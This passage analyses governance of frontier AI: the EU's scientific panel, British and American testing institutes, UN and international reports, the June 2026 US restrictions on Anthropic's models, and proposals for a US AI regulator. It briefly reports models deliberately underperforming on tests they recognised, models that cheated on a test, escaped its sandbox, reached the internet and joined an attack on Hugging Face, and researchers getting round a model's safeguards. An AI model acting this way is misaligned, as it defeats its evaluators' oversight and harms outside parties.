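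The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which are uneven compared with the protections for statisticians. They protect tenure fairly well. Members serve two-year terms, and the listed grounds for dismissal concern conflicts of interest and breaches of confidentiality, so the Commission cannot dismiss a member over a disagreement. Erika McEntarfer had no such protection. But the Commission decides every two years whose term to renew, which gives members who want to stay some reason to be agreeable. It also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation.

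The panel has less control over its work than a statistical agency, which collects its own data and publishes the results without asking anyone. If the panel wants a company's documents, the Commission must first have appointed a panel member as rapporteur for a task. At least 20 members must back the rapporteur's request, and the AI Office may refuse it, giving reasons. If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and two colleagues may read the documents, so the other 57 members may have to vote on an alert without having seen the evidence. The office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it, and the regulation does not require it to explain a closure. The panel must publish its opinions and recommendations, but the regulation doesn't list alerts among them, and it allows secrecy to protect trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests".

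The panel may not need to move out of the Commission. Eurostat, which refused for years to vouch for Greece's deficit figures, is also a department of the Commission, but EU law makes its director-general solely responsible for statistical methods and for the content and timing of releases, and forbids that official to take instructions from governments or EU institutions. Whoever runs the AI Office's tests has no comparable protection. The panel's members must not take instructions, and it would be a small step to let them publish an alert, with trade secrets removed, once the office had closed it.

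The panel is still new. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, which suggests it is at least looking at the right problems.

### Testing by permission

Britain and the United States have government institutes that run their own tests on AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the science ministry. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, Belfield expected an international network of such institutes to do most of the testing, and suggested that regulators might eventually rely on independent tests when deciding whether to allow a model's release.

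No statute obliges companies to submit models to either institute, and both depend on agreements with the companies they test. Mehta points out that CAISI has no mandate to require reports or enforce anything, and that since 2025 it has concentrated on standards, innovation and demonstrable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Outside testers, including national institutes, often see less of a model than the company's own staff do.

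Mehta proposes a score that multiplies the hours each tester spends by a weight for the tester's independence and a weight for access. The access weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, are 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access only through the interface that ordinary customers use. Suppose a company's own team has an independence weight of 0.3, a government institute has a weight of 1, and each works for 1,000 hours.

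- The company's team, with full access, scores 1,000 × 0.3 × 1 = 300.
- The institute, with a customer's access, scores 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 200.
- The same institute with full access would score 1,000.

On these assumptions, the institute gave up access that was worth more than the independence it gained. The EU has done the most to address this, since its AI Office can now demand documents and access from companies and fine those that refuse.

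Politicians can also take part in announcing the results. When CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the autumn of 2025, the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI dominated. A statistics office would not let a minister present its findings that way. The evaluation may well have been right, and other people could repeat the tests because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. But when CAISI tests an unreleased American model, hardly anyone outside can repeat the work.

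### Two international reports

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, which it did in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's job is to summarize existing research on how AI can help or harm people, excluding military uses, in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Assembly wanted the first report ready for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

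The International AI Safety Report is older and less formal. Governments agreed to it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the British government chose Bengio to lead it. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, which did not affect the text because no government has a veto. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

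| | Who chooses the experts | Who can hold back a finding | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The AI Office can close an alert | Published research, and company documents if the office agrees |
| British and American institutes | Their ministries | Their ministries | Their own tests, mostly by agreement with companies |
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | No single government | Published research |
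| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with advisers whom governments nominate | No single government | Published research |

The bodies that can publish most freely also have the least new information. Statisticians are useful to voters because they have both independence and data, and none of these four arrangements offers both yet.

### Why risk is harder to count than jobs

Measuring the risk of AI models would be harder than measuring unemployment, even for an institute fully protected from political interference. Countries agreed decades ago to count people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for work and are looking for it, but there is no comparable agreement on what makes a model dangerous or which tests would show it.

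It is also far easier for a test to show that a model can do something than to show that it cannot. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 200 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Yet if people make a million attempts, they will get about 1,000 dangerous answers. The result also depends on the tester, since a more skilful one might have found a way of asking that worked every time.

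A refusal also matters more when there are few companies. The American jobs survey covers almost 120,000 employers, so one refusal makes no visible difference, but if one of the five to ten frontier developers refuses, the institute knows nothing about a large part of what it is supposed to measure.

Models can react to being tested, a problem with no close equivalent in payroll surveys. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised. In July 2026 Stan reported a more alarming case, which OpenAI had confirmed. Two of its models, trying to cheat on a test, got out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

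A statistics office gains trust by publishing its methods in full, but an institute that tests AI models is partly justified in keeping its questions secret. Publishing its questions about viruses would help people who want to cause harm, and companies could train their models to pass. The institute could still publish its method, results and errors, and let a second institute rerun the tests with the secret questions.

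All this weakens Pettit's claim that such experts can stand in for the public, because two competent testers may disagree about a model, and then their assumptions matter. Few people have the necessary skill, too. Bengio chairs the international report and sits on the EU's panel, and Miles Brundage, another panel member, worked at OpenAI until 2024. The EU bars members from working for an AI company only during their terms. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best, so publishing members' interests, as the panel does, is probably the better safeguard.

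### Who can contest an international panel?

Few people know who sits on these bodies, and voters cannot remove the members. In the conference paper *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) thinks the complaint that international officials form a new oligarchy is serious only for someone who reduces democracy to elections. If citizens can also act as editors, the test is whether anyone can challenge the officials with some prospect of success.

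Pettit thinks people can challenge a body's decisions only if there are reasons that all sides accept as relevant, they know what the body is doing and why, and they trust whoever hears the complaint. He thinks international bodies can meet these conditions, and may occasionally do better than national ones, because the governments that create them are few and powerful and can insist on a clear brief and open decisions. Ordinary people then challenge decisions mainly through representatives, either their own governments or campaign groups that work across borders. Pettit also quotes Majone, who argued that a regulator responsible for a whole continent is harder for any one company or industry to capture.

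Bengio's report and the UN panel meet the condition of openness well, since both exist to publish. The problem is with the representatives. Pettit expects governments to champion their citizens because they must answer to them at home. In the dispute over the EU's threshold, France and Germany championed their companies, and few voters will ever hear of it. Pettit also thinks campaign groups will mostly speak for widely shared interests, because they depend on popular support and unpaid members. That describes Greenpeace better than it describes AI policy groups. The Future of Life Institute, whose guides to the AI Act many people rely on, owes most of its wealth to a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. Its guides may be excellent, but the public did not fund them and so cannot put pressure on the institute by threatening to withdraw funding.

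Pettit limits his optimism to institutions that no country or group of countries dominates. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the cooperation of two governments matters more than that of the other 190 or so. He also assumed that severe penalties would make it very hard for a country to leave an international body it had joined. The United States faced almost no penalty for voting against the UN panel and withholding its support from Bengio's report, because neither body has anything to withhold in return. A panel this weak is unlikely to dominate any country, but it also cannot make a powerful one take its findings seriously.

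His most useful suggestion is that an international body can give people who lose in their own country's politics a second forum. In the 1990s Tasmania's parliament kept laws that discriminated against homosexuals, apparently with majority support. Australia had signed a UN convention that prohibited this, which gave the federal government the legal power to overrule the state.

A second source of measurements could work in a similar way. If an American cabinet secretary announced that a new model was safe, a senator who doubted it would be in a far stronger position if she could cite a British test of the same model. Greece's statisticians were in a stronger position in the same way when Eurostat accepted their figures. Britain's institute has tested American models before their release, but it can do so only while the companies give it access, and an American government that disliked the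 results could press them to stop.

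## Stopping a model's release: the US controls of June 2026

Even when a model's dangers are well measured, someone has to decide whether to stop its release. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, a leading American developer, to withdraw its two most capable models. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

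In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let only selected partners use it. The White House drafted an order in response, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the delay to his worry that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The May draft would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

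Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then choose to show the government a covered model up to 30 days before they give it to other outside partners, and may help officials pick the "trusted partners" who get it early. That part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

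At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had no practical way to tell American users from foreign ones and, by one account, had ninety minutes to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone.

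Anthropic's engineers went to Washington the following Monday. Officials later let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. The German broadcaster DW reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 became available again to American organisations.

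OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. However, a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

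### Sixty secret pages

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but would not reveal its contents. One told Axios that the government was not going to "broadcast" the rules just because they were unclassified. The remark appears in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The nonprofit filed the lawsuit on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme.

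On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets, although the official quoted in August had implied that it was unclassified.

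Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large firms had read the unpublished rules while open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published.

### Who decided, and by what standard

| Decision | Who made it | Published standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models the June order covers | Director of the NSA | None, since the test is classified | None in the order |
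| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | None for AI models | The department itself, or a lawsuit |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Administration officials, by request | None | None, because OpenAI agreed |
| Choice of trusted partners | Officials, with the developers | None | None made public |

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but no earlier letter had reached as far as this one.

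The legal basis for the controls was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet barred nearly all foreigners. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything, because the user never sees the model's code or weights. The Commerce Department might reply that a rival could train an imitation on enough of the model's answers, but its own rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release of the underlying technology, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

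Anthropic could ask the department to reconsider or go to court, but Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter that others signed. Courts rarely settle a new legal question within 18 days, so a company facing such an order has a strong reason to negotiate.

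The decision had little scrutiny inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review applications for export licences (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute. Two days before the letter, Hsiao (2026) wrote that the body that evaluates AI models had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings.

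So the June controls had no standard agreed in advance, and there was only a slow, uncertain way to contest them. They also lacked hands-off control by the legislature. Congress wrote the export law in 2018 and can amend it, but it has never decided when a president may stop an AI model's release. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, made the old republican argument for the rule of law when he objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

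Another lawmaker asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. Republican theorists would call that domination. OpenAI may have limited GPT-5.6 willingly, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Developers hold unchecked power too. Until that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models, and people who never agreed to the risk would have suffered from their mistakes. A company that judges the safety of a launch it profits from is a judge in its own cause. A republican who objects to the government's arrangement in June must therefore also object to letting developers decide alone, as they did before.

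### The government's security case

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to his letter, which Reuters saw and described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A foreign spy agency that did the same might get help breaking into American hospitals, banks or weapons systems.

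The breadth of the ban is easier to defend on those terms. A spy can pose as a student in Toronto, so a ban limited to Russian and Chinese users would have been easy to evade. Secrecy also has a justification, because publishing a method of defeating safeguards teaches it to attackers, and publishing the NSA's tests would reveal which attacks worry it most. Officials also had to act before they could be sure, because the first proof could have been an attack.

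Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. The company thinks that no developer can make safeguards that resist every attack, and that a narrow failure should therefore not be enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people can use.

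Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its account needs as much checking as Lutnick's. Outsiders could have settled much of the dispute by running the same prompts on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but neither side published enough for them to try.

### What officials stood to gain or lose

The government buys the same kind of product it was restricting. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the June order Trump also told agencies to help civilian departments, rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. An official who can hold back a release may therefore want the product early and on good terms.

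The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, concedes that another administration might have acted the same way over Mythos.

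Campaign money supports both sides of the debate over strict AI rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes such rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to the main fund supporting Trump. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in November's elections and the pro-safety groups did well, so politicians may now expect support for strict rules to win them votes as well as donations.

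Data centres, which house the computers that train and run these models, give local politicians a stake in the industry because they bring both construction jobs and complaints about electricity bills. Voters in Alhambra, California, had a proposed data centre ban on their 3 November ballot. A member of Congress could gain by protecting the companies that build data centres or by attacking them, but nothing connects this local pressure to the June decisions.

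Rivalry with China can be a reason to restrict American models or to leave them unrestricted. Trump delayed his order because he feared losing America's lead, and RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that limits on American models hand Chinese developers a victory. Lutnick, however, restricted Fable 5 partly to keep it from Chinese spies.

None of this shows why anyone acted. The government treated OpenAI, whose president had given generously to Trump's cause, more gently than Anthropic, but it restricted both, and a report of a specific weakness is enough to explain the harsher treatment. Asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and also develops competing models, so even its interest is unclear. Transformer's *Washington made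 a frontier AI model disappear* complains that bad relations between the government and Anthropic make it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company. With a published standard and published reasons, a suspicious reader could at least check whether the reasons met the standard.

### Fear and enthusiasm

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, which publishes research on global problems, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one.

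An official can't tell from these figures whether to stop a particular model. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want Fable 5 to help with her accounts, and she may not know whether it is more dangerous than the model she used last month. Her fear also isn't necessarily a passion in Pettit's sense, since many people who build these systems share it.

An incident can turn that unease into the kind of pressure Pettit describes. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the website Hugging Face. Independent investigators counted roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinating on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. If a released model did something similar to a hospital, the public would know who the victims were, as it did with William Horton's. Politicians would find it easy to block the next several models, including harmless ones.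 The people harmed by the delay, such as the owners of a small firm whose programmers could have used a better model to find a security flaw before attackers did, would never know they had been harmed.

Enthusiasm for AI distorts decisions less visibly. The polls show no mass movement for faster AI, but investors, executives and officials who want growth can phone the president. The calls before 21 May reportedly weakened the order, and whatever their merits, other citizens had no similar chance to be heard. Trump opened the June order by refusing to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. Officials may explain away a bad test result if they have promised growth, or exaggerate it if they have promised safety.

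Public anger probably did not cause the June controls, because the public learned of them only after the models had become unavailable. Fear among officials may have played a part, though a calm official might also have acted quickly on a report of a security flaw.

### Why a release is harder than an interest rate

The administration may not be entirely to blame for the missing standard, because one is difficult to write. Suppose an official estimates that releasing a model today carries a 1 in 100 chance of a cyberattack costing $50 billion, and that giving companies 30 days to repair their software first would halve that chance. Waiting would then prevent an expected $250 million of damage, which justifies a delay that costs the developer and its customers $100 million. An equally careful official who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would release the model at once, because waiting would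 prevent only an expected $25 million of damage.

Events will seldom show which of them was right, because even on the more pessimistic estimate, 99 such releases in 100 would pass without an attack. By contrast, a central bank with an inflation target finds out within a year or two whether it missed, and so does the public.

A central bank can also reverse a mistake at its next meeting. Anthropic showed that a company can switch off a model in ninety minutes, so releasing a model that stays on the developer's computers is more reversible than it sounds. But nobody can take back the flaws that users have used it to find or the answers that rivals have copied. If a developer lets people download the model itself, the release is permanent.

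Interest rate decisions help savers one year and borrowers another, but the costs of the June controls fell on foreign users, Anthropic's foreign staff and its customers, while people who had never used the models shared the benefit. A bank on the list of trusted partners can also find and repair its weaknesses early, while a bank left off it waits, without knowing why, and may be the easier target. Majone and Tucker wanted elected politicians to make choices like these.

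Sentencing is a closer parallel, because people agree more that sentences should be consistent than on how severe they should be. Anthropic's complaint about GPT-5.5 was also about consistency, since it claimed the government had treated two similar models differently. Technical staff could test that claim without deciding how much risk the country should accept.

### The case for leaving it to elected leaders

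Alexander Hamilton listed "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" in *The Federalist 70* as advantages of a single executive, and all four matter when someone reports a dangerous flaw in a model and the government must respond quickly. A president also sees intelligence that a commission might not, and can weigh a decision about an AI model against a trade negotiation or a war. If he blocks a useful model or allows a disastrous one, voters know whom to blame.

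The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that decisions about nuclear strategy require technical knowledge but also judgments about how many lives to risk and for what. Physicists and generals have no special competence in those judgments, he argued, so their expertise gives them no claim to rule. Similarly, a computer scientist may know exactly how often a model will help an attacker but has no better claim than anyone else to say how often is acceptable.

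Many critics of the June controls accept part of this. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to override him. But the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any choke point will become a tool of political power for whoever inherits it, and prefers that developers share models with government testers voluntarily.

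But elected control depends on voters being able to see what their leaders did. Four days before the midterm elections, the government refused to release the framework, so nobody voting on 3 November could judge the rules or how officials had applied them. The government could keep secret how to defeat a safeguard and still publish who decides, which kinds of danger count and how a company can appeal. Dahl's argument also supports control by an elected Congress at least as well as control by a president, and Congress has yet to vote on any of this.

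Urgency justifies letting an official act before anyone can review the decision, but the decision should still be reviewed afterward. An elected official could stop a release for 30 days, giving written reasons, and need approval from a court or Congress to extend the stop. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the reported clearance. Both restrictions would have fit within a 30-day limit, and the companies would have known from the first evening when they could expect a hearing.

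## Proposals for an independent AI regulator in the United States

The June controls convinced people who agree on little else that the United States needs a standing regulator for frontier models. By September the head of Google DeepMind, the Treasury Secretary, several law professors and members of both parties in Congress had backed one. Many of them wanted it to be independent of the president, which the Supreme Court had made very difficult on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

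### Four designs

A commission is the most familiar design. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) suggests one with five members, including a chair. It could investigate AI companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts would review its decisions. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund the commission. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for an independent commission, to keep "political or retributive motives" out of decisions about models.

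Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July. It is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers have to join and pay for. FINRA writes and enforces its members' rules under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit a new model to Hassabis's proposed body up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test whether the model could deceive people or help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

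Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a similar one. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, the regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would set safety standards together. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and nobody had settled who would pay. Thomas had proposed the same model in April, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) works out most of the details that Hassabis and the Treasury left open.

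Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest proposal, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came from the Republican Jay Obernolte in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that test models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for never mentioning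 CAISI, the testing institute the Commerce Department already runs. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also relies on private testers, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

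Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that standards should be written outside government. He points out that the leading developers already publish safety frameworks and test their models, but nobody independent checks that they followed their own procedures. He wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify that each company has met it. He cites the private boards that write accounting rules as a precedent.

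In the table, the second column follows Thomas's design, and the last follows the accounting boards.

| | Commission | FINRA-style body | Commerce Department regulator | Private standards board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Probably the president, with the Senate's consent | Developers elect the industry members; independent members need support from both groups | The Commerce Secretary, in the July FRONTIER Act | A foundation, subject to a veto by public regulators |
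| Who can dismiss | The president | Only the board | The Secretary or the president | The foundation |
| Who pays | Undecided, perhaps AI companies | Companies that sell computing power, through a levy | Probably Congress | Industry, through the foundation |
| What standard binds | The commission's own rules | Rules that the supervising agency has approved | FRONTIER: no federal safety standard. MONITOR: approval before release. SAFE AI: government safety standards | A written standard that auditors check |
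| Who can override | Courts, and Congress by law | The supervising agency | The Secretary, the president, courts | Whoever gives the standard legal force |
| How firms appeal | To the courts | To the board, then the supervising agency, then the courts | To the courts | Through the courts or agency that enforces the standard |
| How citizens appeal | By commenting on draft rules and sometimes by suing | By commenting on some proposals | By pressing for stronger state laws and, under SAFE AI, by suing for harm | By commenting on drafts |

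### The president's power to dismiss

On 14 September President Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis, who quotes the post, reads it as a warning. Since *Slaughter*, he argues, almost every federal agency answers to the White House, so any proposed new agency would be run by an official the president can fire. Republicans also object that a strong and smart president protects people only while he stays that way and remains in office.

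Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress has the power to create a truly independent AI commission. The Federal Reserve kept its protection from presidential removal because of the precedent set by the early national banks, and AI regulation has no similar precedent. The commission would also have much the same powers as the Federal Trade Commission, which lost its protection. The proposals include four ways to work around the ruling that ended it.

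Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce the promise. Breaking it would be embarrassing, and might also be expensive if investors had come to rely on the commission. But the president could still choose to break it, and it would not bind his successor. The promise would be better than no promise, but it would not count as protection by republican standards.

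Long terms do little to protect the heads of public agencies from dismissal. Congress gave the director of the FBI a ten-year term in 1976, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. A long term does force a president who wants a change to fire the official openly instead of waiting for a vacancy.

Congress could instead create a body without executive power, and Roberts left some room for this in *Slaughter*. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a temporary, bipartisan commission of members of Congress, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and public interest representatives, which would have six months to make its first report. Baird cites the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, many of whose recommendations Congress turned into law. Congress could also set up a permanent body to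 test models and publish the results, much as the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes data on jobs.

Such a body could not stop a release, and Congress probably could not make the body's findings binding on anyone who can. In 1985 Congress told the Comptroller General, who runs its audit office and whom only Congress can remove, to work out budget cuts that the president then had to order. The Supreme Court struck this down the next year in *Bowsher v. Synar*, because an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Congress could still require the Commerce Secretary to answer each adverse test report in writing before a model went on sale. Pettit's argument supports this arrangement more clearly than it supports the others, because measuring a model is separate from deciding what to do about it, and politicians would still make the decisions.

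Thomas proposes a private non-profit company as the regulator because the president can remove federal officials but not the company's directors. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Thomas accepts that any agency supervising the company will now follow the party in power, so he seeks independence for the company itself.

A private regulator would still need a government agency to supervise it, because American courts do not let Congress hand lawmaking power to private parties. The agency has to approve the regulator's rules before they take effect, and some courts have also required that it be able to rewrite them. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court ruled against the arrangement in 2022 because the commission could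 not change the authority's rules, and within weeks Congress gave the commission the power to do so. *Slaughter* concerned the same commission, so the president can now dismiss the commissioners who hold that power.

Thomas would limit the agency's edits to listed subjects and require it to give reasons, hear public comments and defend its changes in court. These are good republican safeguards that would make interference slower and easier to see, but they would not stop a president willing to interfere openly. The president could also cut off the body's funding by having the supervising agency reject its budget, unless the law set the minimum Thomas proposes.

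Congress cannot make a body private just by calling it that. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, is formally a non-profit corporation. But the SEC appoints its members, and in a 2010 Supreme Court case everyone agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. The Court then struck down part of its members' protection from dismissal. If the government chose an AI regulator's board to keep industry from controlling it, the board might lose the legal protection that making it private was meant to provide.

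### Firms in place of politicians

If a private board is outside the president's control because companies run it, the companies judge their own cases. A developer earns the revenue from a model it releases, which may be billions of dollars, while a politician's stake in the release is usually indirect.

A Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that gave low ratings could lose the business to a rival. Many bonds with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless. FINRA tries to avoid capture by giving public governors a majority on its board, but the article warns that conflicts of interest among those governors can shift a board's attention away from public priorities over time.

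Thomas counts 12 public governors on FINRA's board and 10 from the industry. If the ten vote together, they need two of the twelve to pass a measure and only one to block it with a tie. Thomas wants a similar balance for AI, with two or three more independent members than industry ones. He also wants each new independent member to win majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents, so that companies respect the people judging them. That would let a handful of developers reject anyone they expected to be strict. This differs from Australia, where all the parties have accepted how boundary commissioners are chosen, because those parties together represent nearly all voters, while AI developers do not represent the people a model might harm.

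Thomas partly answers the objection that the industry would capture the regulator. Rivals want each other watched, and because any given rule costs some firms more than others, some developer will usually gain from its enforcement. This argument holds for rules that divide the industry, such as one on how to store model weights, but not for rules that cost every developer money, such as a month's delay before each release. The public may need that second kind of rule most.

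Making membership voluntary at first would make the problem worse. Until membership became compulsory, a company could leave if it disliked its test results, so the body would be under the most pressure to please its members while it was setting its first precedents.

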